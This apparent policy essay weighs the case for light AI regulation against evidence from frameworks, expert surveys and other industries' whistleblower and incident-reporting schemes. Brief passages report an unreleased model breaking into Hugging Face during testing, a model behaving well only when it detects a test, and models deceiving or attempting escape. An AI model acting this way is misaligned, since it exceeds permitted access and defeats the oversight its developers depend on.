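This near-match doesn't settle who is right about the free cuts. The models contain none because their builders assumed that anything profitable would already have happened. The IPCC's 16 percent has the opposite weakness, since it counts only monetary costs. Some drivers prefer a gasoline car because they are used to it or like how it performs, and a price comparison misses what they would lose by switching. Others lack information, cannot afford the higher purchase price or distrust a new technology,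 and somebody has to pay for charging stations. The IPCC acknowledges such barriers but leaves them out of its totals.

Kotchen and colleagues suspect that the true costs lie between the bottom-up and top-down estimates. Studies of particular emissions programs often find that they cost far more than expected, while many studies of broader environmental policies find that they cost considerably less than top-down models predicted. The researchers therefore suggest revising bottom-up costs upward and top-down costs downward, but do not estimate how much of the 16 percent would remain.

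### Why companies might not adopt a cheap AI rule

Applied to AI, the objection is that companies would publish safety frameworks or share incident reports without a law if doing so were worth the trouble. Defenders of a no-regret rule therefore have to identify the failure that stops companies from doing so.

One candidate is that some of the harm falls on outsiders. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing. A company deciding whether to use that much more computing will probably give its own losses from a break-in more weight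 than Hugging Face's. This argument doesn't depend on catastrophe, so it passes the climate convention. But a duty to report incidents would not have made OpenAI monitor the model, and could only have helped other companies avoid the same mistake.

Companies also know things about their models that customers cannot check, so a careful company may struggle to charge more for its care. Companies sometimes have reasons to keep quiet even when their own policies call for openness. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one case. Under Anthropic's old safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic later acknowledged that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

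Finally, a company that discloses alone gives its rivals information and its critics material to use against it, and gets nothing similar in return. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If every large developer must disclose, none is put at a disadvantage by doing so. This is the best reply to the objection that nothing is free, because it explains why companies might all welcome a rule that none of them would follow alone.

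AI rules have hidden costs too. An estimate that counts only the hours spent writing a report omits senior managers' attention, any delay while lawyers check the text, and the loss of frank internal memos that lawyers discourage. If the climate pattern holds for AI, which nobody has yet shown, estimates built up from staff hours will be too low and broad forecasts of lost innovation too high.

### What a mandate adds

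A rule also has to change something beyond what would have happened anyway, which economists call additionality. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the companies said in their frameworks when they would halt a model's deployment, and eight said when they would halt development. A California State Senate press release presented SB 53 as codifying such voluntary commitments to create a level playing field.

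Suppose that publishing frameworks costs the industry c a year and brings ordinary benefits b, and that without a law companies would abandon a share d of the practice. The law preserves only that share, so its benefits are d × b and its costs are d × c plus a fixed yearly cost F for agency staff and filing. It is no-regret only if d × (b − c) is at least F. With made-up figures of $10 million for b, $4 million for c and $1 million for F, companies would have to be on course to abandon at least 17 percent of the practice. If they would abandon only 5 percent, the law loses $0.7 million a year when the risk is nil. A mandate can therefore be cheap and still not be no-regret, even when the practice itself is worth its cost.

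Estimating d is hard, partly because companies may have acted in expectation of the laws. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The EU's duties began and California passed SB 53 that same year, so some of the seemingly voluntary adoption may be an early effect of regulation. A mandate would add most at companies with no framework, if it covers them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged four of the nine companies it assessed to publish a full framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

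### Weakened frameworks and dropped promises

The best-known case is Anthropic, whose 2023 policy implied that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It moved some of those safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

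Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its old policy had allowed it to relax them if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

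Anthropic's main justification was that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not, a pressure it had described less than six months earlier when it endorsed SB 53. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something similar in 2024, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced returns.

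SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but it did not prevent the change. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that a company could discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The pause promise was also not in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the statute.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

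The broadest evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frameworks by seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", then replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates". The 75 percent falls to slightly under half if the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted as changes.

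Zhu also checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions described the changes. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 64 percent of material changes were missing from it or described only vaguely. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0, yet omitted or only vaguely described 58 of its 86 material changes. Companies identified strengthened commitments more often than weakened ones, but this gap disappeared when Zhu gave credit for vague descriptions. Language models did much of the classifying, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

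These are changes to documents, and a company's conduct can change in the opposite direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found weaker commitments in new versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, but notes that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. Nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI's record is mixed. In August 2026 it made its costly monitoring mandatory, a day after Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that it had broken up the team assessing catastrophic risks.

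### How a law could prevent dilution

Companies do go back on voluntary promises, so d is probably well above zero. But a law that requires a framework without setting its content mainly stops companies from abandoning the document. SB 53 also obliges them to follow what they have written, which could make matters worse, because a company that faces fines for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. In Zhu's figures, 78 percent of changes weakened commitments in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent did afterward, but there were too few revisions to tell whether the law made a difference.

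Setting minimum safeguards would prevent more dilution, but it would also bring back the costs of heavier rules. As a cheaper addition, Zhu proposes making companies list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. SB 53 requires only a justification. The EU's Code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a company can meet that with general statements.

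A marked-up copy showing every edit would also satisfy Zhu's proposal, and it costs almost nothing to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. For one of those five, which Zhu examined closely, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries failed to identify two. However, the copy did not distinguish important edits from minor ones, so a company making hundreds of small changes could still hide a weakened promise among them.

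## What experts who disagree about AI risk agree on

Nobody has measured how much harm light AI rules prevent. Their supporters instead often cite endorsements from people who disagree sharply about the danger. If someone who expects a catastrophe soon and someone who thinks one is remote both want whistleblower protection, a legislator can adopt it without deciding which of them is right.

### Joint statements by opponents

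Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They still disagreed about it when they published a joint proposal a few weeks after the veto, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). But both were deeply uncertain how far AI would advance within a decade, and they worried that a public that knew little about what companies were building might pass ill-informed laws or fail to pass one it needed. They wrote that transparency was "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other possible regulations.

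They proposed four measures:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, as its own safety plan defines one. It would not have to reveal how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic does with its constitution and OpenAI with its model spec.
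- Companies would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could black out trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
- Employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law would get protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

The second measure has the clearest everyday benefit, because it lets users tell a fault from a deliberate choice even if no model ever becomes dangerous. The list does not include incident reporting. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that each measure could be either public policy or a voluntary commitment, so their agreement does not settle whether governments should require any of them.

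Kokotajlo signed a second joint statement a year later. He, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others had written *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the world within years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) devoted a section to why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. That November, the two groups nevertheless published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where several of them looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

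The statement says that governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection, legal safe harbors for independent researchers, and detailed reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end. The public should learn of safety incidents quickly, though the statement does not spell out a legal duty to report them. The statement also goes well beyond information rules, saying that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.

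The authors also wrote that transparency is useful "in a variety of worldviews", even if AI never automates AI research or matches the best humans. This is close to a no-regret claim, but they don't say how large the benefit would be in that case or compare it with the cost. They still disagree about what would keep advanced AI safe. Kapoor and Narayanan think that mechanisms other than alignment (training AI to act on human values) can help manage it, while the *AI 2027* team expects those mechanisms to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The two camps could therefore want different responses to the same safety report.

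### What surveys have found

The joint statements represent only a few people. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 of the 303 experts they approached about 27 possible measures. The experts said whether they thought each measure would effectively reduce risk in each of four categories and whether it was technically feasible. They also picked their top ten measures.

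| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk, by category | Experts who put it in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Independent audits before a model's release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 54% |

Someone who picked ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37 percent of the time, so all three did clearly better than chance. The order among them means less, because if all 76 experts answered, the gap between incident reporting and whistleblower protection is about one person. Publishing safety cases, one of the four measures Ball and Kokotajlo chose, ranked far lower.

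The experts judged broader rules than the ones American states have passed. The survey's incident reporting included near-misses and security threats, while California's law mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone. The survey's whistleblower protection covered concerns in general, while California's covers only employees who work on critical safety risks.

The survey also asked experts to assume competent regulators and ignore costs, and few of them came from industry. Its results are therefore some evidence of how much harm a rule might prevent, but not of whether the rule is worth its costs. An expert who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible could still agree that incident reporting would make one less likely. An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), is even less directly relevant to regulation. Its 51 respondents judged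 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and a practice that is sensible for a company may still be a bad legal requirement.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Some argued that a precisely defined limit gradually stops matching the danger it is meant to capture, and that a limit set too early could block harmless progress. One preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring because it would let people decide what to do as events unfold,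 which is the option-value argument.

According to the paper's summary, almost all of the researchers favored transparency, but the detailed results describe only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits. These findings are compatible because a researcher can want both. The interviewees were a small, non-random sample drawn from 182 invitations, and one author developed the categories alone.

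The researchers who favored transparency often wanted companies to report how far they had automated their own research and how they were using unreleased models. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their strongest research systems for internal use. If that happens, a report published at a model's release could come late or never. State laws address internal use only through confidential summaries of its risks.

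Consensus also depends on who is asked. A small consultation of civil society groups by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) found strong agreement on whistleblower protection and mandatory audits, but also on legally binding red lines, the measure that divided the researchers. In a Council on Foreign Relations poll of 350 experts, almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). That is a reason for governments to act, but it doesn't favor light rules over heavy ones.

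The public also wants regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose safety-first policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap on either of the other two questions. Political ideology did not predict support for regulation.

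These results show broad demand, but they are weak evidence of support for any particular rule. The survey did not ask about incident reporting or whistleblowers, and respondents rated even the less popular options, including self-regulation by companies, above the middle of the scale. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about putting safety first than other respondents, so a consensus among experts and officials may not match the public's priorities.

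### What rival proposals take for granted

Policy proposals can also share premises that their authors never agreed on in person. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk; a proposal from 24 scholars; *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups; SB 1047; and a framework from four US senators. It lists the conditions that would have to hold for each proposal to work, then counts how many proposals rely on each condition.

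| Assumption | Proposals that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Companies need safety and risk-management frameworks or standards | All five |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | All five |
| Companies' disclosures about AI development are useful | All five |
| Government has the talent for technical work such as setting standards | Four |
| Independent auditors exist and are able to audit AI systems | Four |
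| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | Four |
| AI governance needs a way to monitor AI's effects | Four |
| AI governance needs a framework for reporting incidents | Three |

The proposals differed more over techniques. Only two or three relied on watermarking AI output, tracing harms back to a model, or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. The scholars and the senators called for licensing some frontier models. SB 1047 did not, but it was the only proposal that relied on developers being able to shut a model down completely. Only OpenAI gave companies the main responsibility for oversight, and some of its 2023 commitments no longer apply.

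Mina Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in the assumptions that proposals share, for example by funding better channels for sharing information, because this would help several proposals at once and keep later choices open. This is sound advice, partly because some of the assumptions aren't yet true. Incident reporting has no standard format, and the auditing industry has conflicts of interest and poorly defined standards. If a premise shared by four proposals is false, all four could fail. Spending on government expertise or auditing standards would help even a legislature that hadn't decided which rules to adopt.

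The count overstates agreement in some places. OpenAI's document did not mention disclosing anything to the government, but it counts as favoring disclosure because it proposed telling other AI companies about vulnerabilities and publishing a system card. The comparison also includes only proposals for governing AI, so it leaves out people who want no such governance. Mina Narayanan and colleagues warn that agreement can hide complexity, and that people who fear the same catastrophe may want measures that cannot replace one another.

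### How far agreement supports a rule

In the earlier worked example, light rules are the best choice across a wide range of estimates of the danger, so we would expect optimists and pessimists to agree on them if the rules are low-regret. But the example assumes that light rules prevent a fifth of the damage. If they prevent almost none, both groups are wrong, and we couldn't tell from their agreement. Agreement between people who disagree about the danger can show that the case for a rule doesn't depend on one estimate of the danger, but not that the rule works.

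The joint statements are also less independent than they look, because Kokotajlo signed both. Signing one is also easy. The companies that would have to write the reports and pay the auditors would bear most of the cost, and a signatory can support a measure without estimating that cost.

Terms such as "transparency" and "audit" cover a wide range of rules. "Transparency" could mean the short report that California asks of smaller frontier developers, or the full test results that signatories of the EU's Code give to the AI Office. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company followed its own framework, whereas the Asterisk statement calls for auditors to evaluate the safety of the systems themselves, which costs far more but could find far more problems.

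Agreement has often broken down over actual bills. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) examines three writers, Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, who accept that AI could cause disasters and that targeted rules are needed. But Ball and Rozenshtein criticized SB 1047, Frazier opposed New York's RAISE Act, and all three supported a federal ban on state AI laws. They objected to vague terms, poorly funded state enforcement and the burden on smaller developers. Salib replied that such objections apply to almost any law, and that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow.

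Salib is right that some of these objections would rule out nearly any statute, but both bills required more than disclosure. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks, so someone could consistently support the four transparency measures and oppose that version. Ball's support for a ban on state laws is harder to reconcile with passing transparency legislation soon, since Salib saw almost no prospect of a federal safety law. Ball's position is consistent with the joint proposal only because the proposal allowed for voluntary commitments.

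The camps also differ over how much light rules matter. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the institutions and habits that slow its effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics overlook these institutions and habits because both groups think AI's capabilities decide the outcome. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing those capabilities.

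Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. On this view, rules for a few frontier developers can be worthwhile and still leave most of the work of managing risk undone. They also plan to measure whether AI can conduct open-ended research, partly to get early warnings, and their first results suggest that it can't yet. Better disclosure from companies would help test such forecasts, which people on either side of the dispute can value.

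### The charge that light rules achieve little

Some people who think superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and who want an international ban on building it, regard light rules as nearly worthless against that danger. They argue that most leading companies already publish safety frameworks and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. In their view, mandatory tests may miss the worst dangers, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe may also recognize a test and behave well during it. Incident reports depend on luck, since the first serious incident may go unnoticed or come too late. Whistleblower protection imposes almost no burden, but they think it adds only a little evidence of misconduct.

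Parts of this case are strong. Companies' changes to their own frameworks support the first point, and the point about luck applies fully to the state laws' narrow definition of an incident. It applies less to the broader reporting that Uuk's experts rated, because near-misses happen more often than disasters.

Even so, people who hold this view usually welcome light rules when a legislature passes them. They disagree about where to spend effort. Suppose someone puts the chance of a large risk at 80 percent and thinks light rules would prevent only 1 of the 100 units of damage in the worked example. Light rules lower that person's expected cost from 80 to 79.5, while strict rules lower it to 62. This person should support light rules if they don't make strict rules less likely, but should not campaign for them if doing so would reduce the chance of strict rules by more than about 3 percentage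 points.

Supporters of light rules reply that such rules make stronger ones easier to adopt later. The general evidence for this is thin. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence that people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one (the "foot-in-the-door" effect). Legislatures may also behave differently from individuals.

### The case against rules written for AI

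Other critics reject AI-specific safety rules because they doubt the danger or put innovation first. According to Salib, the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation in particular as of mid-2025. Soon after taking office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which Salib says contained no substantive safety mandates. Agreement among researchers who already take catastrophic risk seriously carries little weight with these critics, and for them only a rule's ordinary benefits could justify its cost.

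Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, accepts that the risks are real but argues that regulating them early is bad politics, because companies feel the paperwork at once while a rule against future dangers improves nobody's life in the near term. Early warnings can also damage safety advocates' credibility. Leicht's example is AI-designed pathogens, which advocates used to make the danger vivid to policymakers. The advocates lost some standing when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

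Leicht would rather build expert institutions such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, which face less organized opposition and could advise governments when the dangers become clearer. Leicht concedes that the argument weakens if dangerous capabilities arrive without smaller warnings first. A rule that benefited people straight away would also escape much of the objection. Defenders of incident reporting or transparency therefore need to show near-term benefits, which neither the surveys nor the joint statements measure.

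Building institutions and imposing light rules can also go together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that existing regulators could use their current powers to act on many of the problems that incident reports reveal. That would reduce the amount of new law needed, though a law would still have to require companies to file the reports.

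## Studies of similar rules in other industries

A no-regret rule has to bring noticeable benefits even if no catastrophe is coming. Endorsements are not evidence that a rule does this, and the AI laws are too new to provide any. But governments have imposed similar duties on banks, airlines, mines and restaurants, and economists have measured some of the results. The best measurements are of whistleblower programs and public disclosure. Researchers have mostly compared how incident reporting schemes work, so there is much less evidence about how much harm they prevent.

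### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales asked who first revealed alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. For each case they read about 800 news articles to find the person or institution that first revealed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

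Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, exposed 7 percent. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas outside investigators have to look for it. Among the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

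Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for whether an industry was heavily regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The three settled rewards in their sample averaged $46.7 million.

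The study also tested whether rewards attract baseless accusations, and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. This is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out employee complaints that wasted investigators' time but never led to a shareholder suit. The totals imply that only about 22 of the 152 cases were in health care, so the 41 percent figure rests on roughly nine employees.

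Protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them did not appear to increase the share of frauds that employees exposed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting, and strengthened employees' protection against dismissal. Afterward, that share fell from 18 to 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job does little to make up for being ostracized, and does not help if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out.

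This is a weak test of protection, though. The sample ends about two years after the act, and several other reforms took effect around the same time. The figures are also shares of a total, so the rise in auditors' share from 6 to 24 percent would have pushed employees' share down even if as many employees had come forward. Still, SB 53 combines the same two elements, an internal channel and protection against retaliation, and the best-known study of fraud detection provides no evidence that they are enough.

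### Whether whistleblowers deter fraud

Preventing fraud is better than exposing it, but a study of detected frauds cannot measure prevention. Berger and Lee tried to measure how much fraud the SEC's whistleblower program prevented. The program, which began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

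The program covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee used state law to form one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own broad false claims acts. If the pension fund of one of these jurisdictions owned shares in a company, fraud at that company could count as fraud against the government there, and a whistleblower could already seek a reward. The new program added less risk for these companies, so Berger and Lee compared them with companies that faced such a threat for the first time.

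The study measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that someone has manipulated them. The score fell by 12 to 22 percent more at the newly exposed companies, depending on the statistical model. The earlier state laws also appeared to cut the score, by 11.5 percent, and the effect was greater where the rewards were larger.

Berger and Lee then roughly estimated what this is worth. Other research suggests that about 11 percent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time, and that fraud costs an expected 1.7 percent of the stock market's value each year. Cutting both by 17 percent, the middle of their range, would prevent fraud at about 1.9 percent of companies and save 0.29 percent of market value a year, or $29 million for a company worth $10 billion. The estimate assumes that the frauds the program prevents are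 as costly as the average fraud, and that a lower F-score means proportionately less fraud.

Their study did not measure costs. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) offers indirect evidence on whether the benefits exceeded the costs. It compares the share prices of American companies with those of foreign companies not covered by the whistleblower rules, around 21 events in the making of those rules. American shares did significantly better, which suggests that investors expected the average company to gain on balance. Share prices reflect expected compliance costs, so this is closer to a test of the no-regret claim than the fraud figures are. But other news could also have moved prices around those events, and investors' gains don't include what the program cost the government.

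Part of that cost is sorting through useless tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The agency paid awards to 48 people during the year, denied them to 275 and permanently barred five claimants for repeated frivolous claims. Awards come from wrongdoers' penalties, so taxpayers don't fund them directly, but staff still have to process the tips.

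SB 53 is unlikely to cause such a flood of reports because it defines covered employees narrowly, which limits both useless and useful reports.

The SEC's whistleblower reward would be hard to copy. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, the most California can fine a developer for one violation of SB 53. Even a 30 percent share would be no more than $300,000 per violation, a modest sum for someone who may never work in the industry again. A reward large enough to change behavior would require much higher fines or public money, and either would make the rule more expensive.

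### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, the space agency. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

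Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting schemes in nine American industries and call aviation's the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator. They explain that a scheme can aim to learn from mistakes or to hold people responsible for them, but the two aims usually call for opposite designs, because people report mistakes more freely when they won't be punished and accountability depends on penalties. Few schemes manage both, so a government that wants both may need two schemes.

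They also argue that regulators may not want to hear about incidents, because a long list of them can make the regulator look bad. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to discourage reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone, benefits from similar independence. Companies cooperate with its investigations partly to get access to the findings.

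Wei and Heim compared designs and did not estimate how many accidents any scheme prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and the whole country adopted confidential reporting at once, so there is no comparison group. The evidence for confidential reporting is therefore that pilots are willing to use it and that what they report is plausibly valuable.

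The AI laws fall awkwardly between the two designs. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not regulate AI companies, much as NASA does not regulate aviation. But the reports are compulsory, a large developer can be fined for failing to file one, and SB 53 has no equivalent of aviation's waiver for people who report their own mistakes. In Illinois, reports also go to the Attorney General, so developers must disclose their mistakes to a law enforcement office.

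### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest precedent for compulsory AI incident reports is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It required companies to report crashes in which a self-driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, had been operating within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones.

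In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving self-driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. NHTSA warned against using such counts to rank companies, because it did not know how far each company's cars had driven. Companies whose cars send them crash data automatically also learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous.

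The same problem would arise with AI. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more cases of deception or attempted escape than one that does not monitor them, which adds to the incentive to monitor less.

The crash reports also gave regulators a simple offense to pursue. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Proving that the car's design was unsafe would have been much harder than proving that a report omitted something visible on video. AI regulators would get this benefit only where someone outside the company has a record to compare with the report.

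NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025 without needing new legislation. It gave companies five days to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of most crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage.

### The long argument over CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 but left the details for later. Covered organizations will have to report a serious cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. New York and Illinois use the same 72-hour test for AI incidents.

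Congress left CISA to define which organizations and incidents the law covers. The agency's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (April 2024), came with official estimates for an 11-year period. The trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive reported the totals, and CRN reported the number of small organizations.

| Item | CISA's estimate over 11 years |
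|---|---|
| Organizations covered | 316,244 |
| Of which small | 310,855 |
| Reports filed | 210,525 |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
| Cost to the federal government | $1.2 billion |

These figures work out to about $400 a year for each covered organization and about $5,700 of government spending for each report. Industry's costs include reading the rule and keeping records as well as filing reports, so organizations that never suffer an attack also pay. The government's share is nearly as large as industry's because agencies have to receive, analyze and act on the reports. The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* noted that CISA had requested an extra $116 million in its budget to carry out the rule.

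In *CIRCIA*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Jaikaran (2024) compared the rule's total cost of about $2.6 billion with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024 alone. At those figures, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced annual losses by about one part in 1,900. The comparison does not show that the rule would achieve even this small reduction, because much cybercrime hits people and companies outside the rule, and a report filed after an attack mainly helps the next potential victim, if CISA can warn them in time. Jaikaran listed CISA's ability to produce useful intelligence from the reports among the questions for Congress.

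The costs are only estimates, because the rule still isn't in force. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover less, cost less and fit better with other federal reporting rules. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

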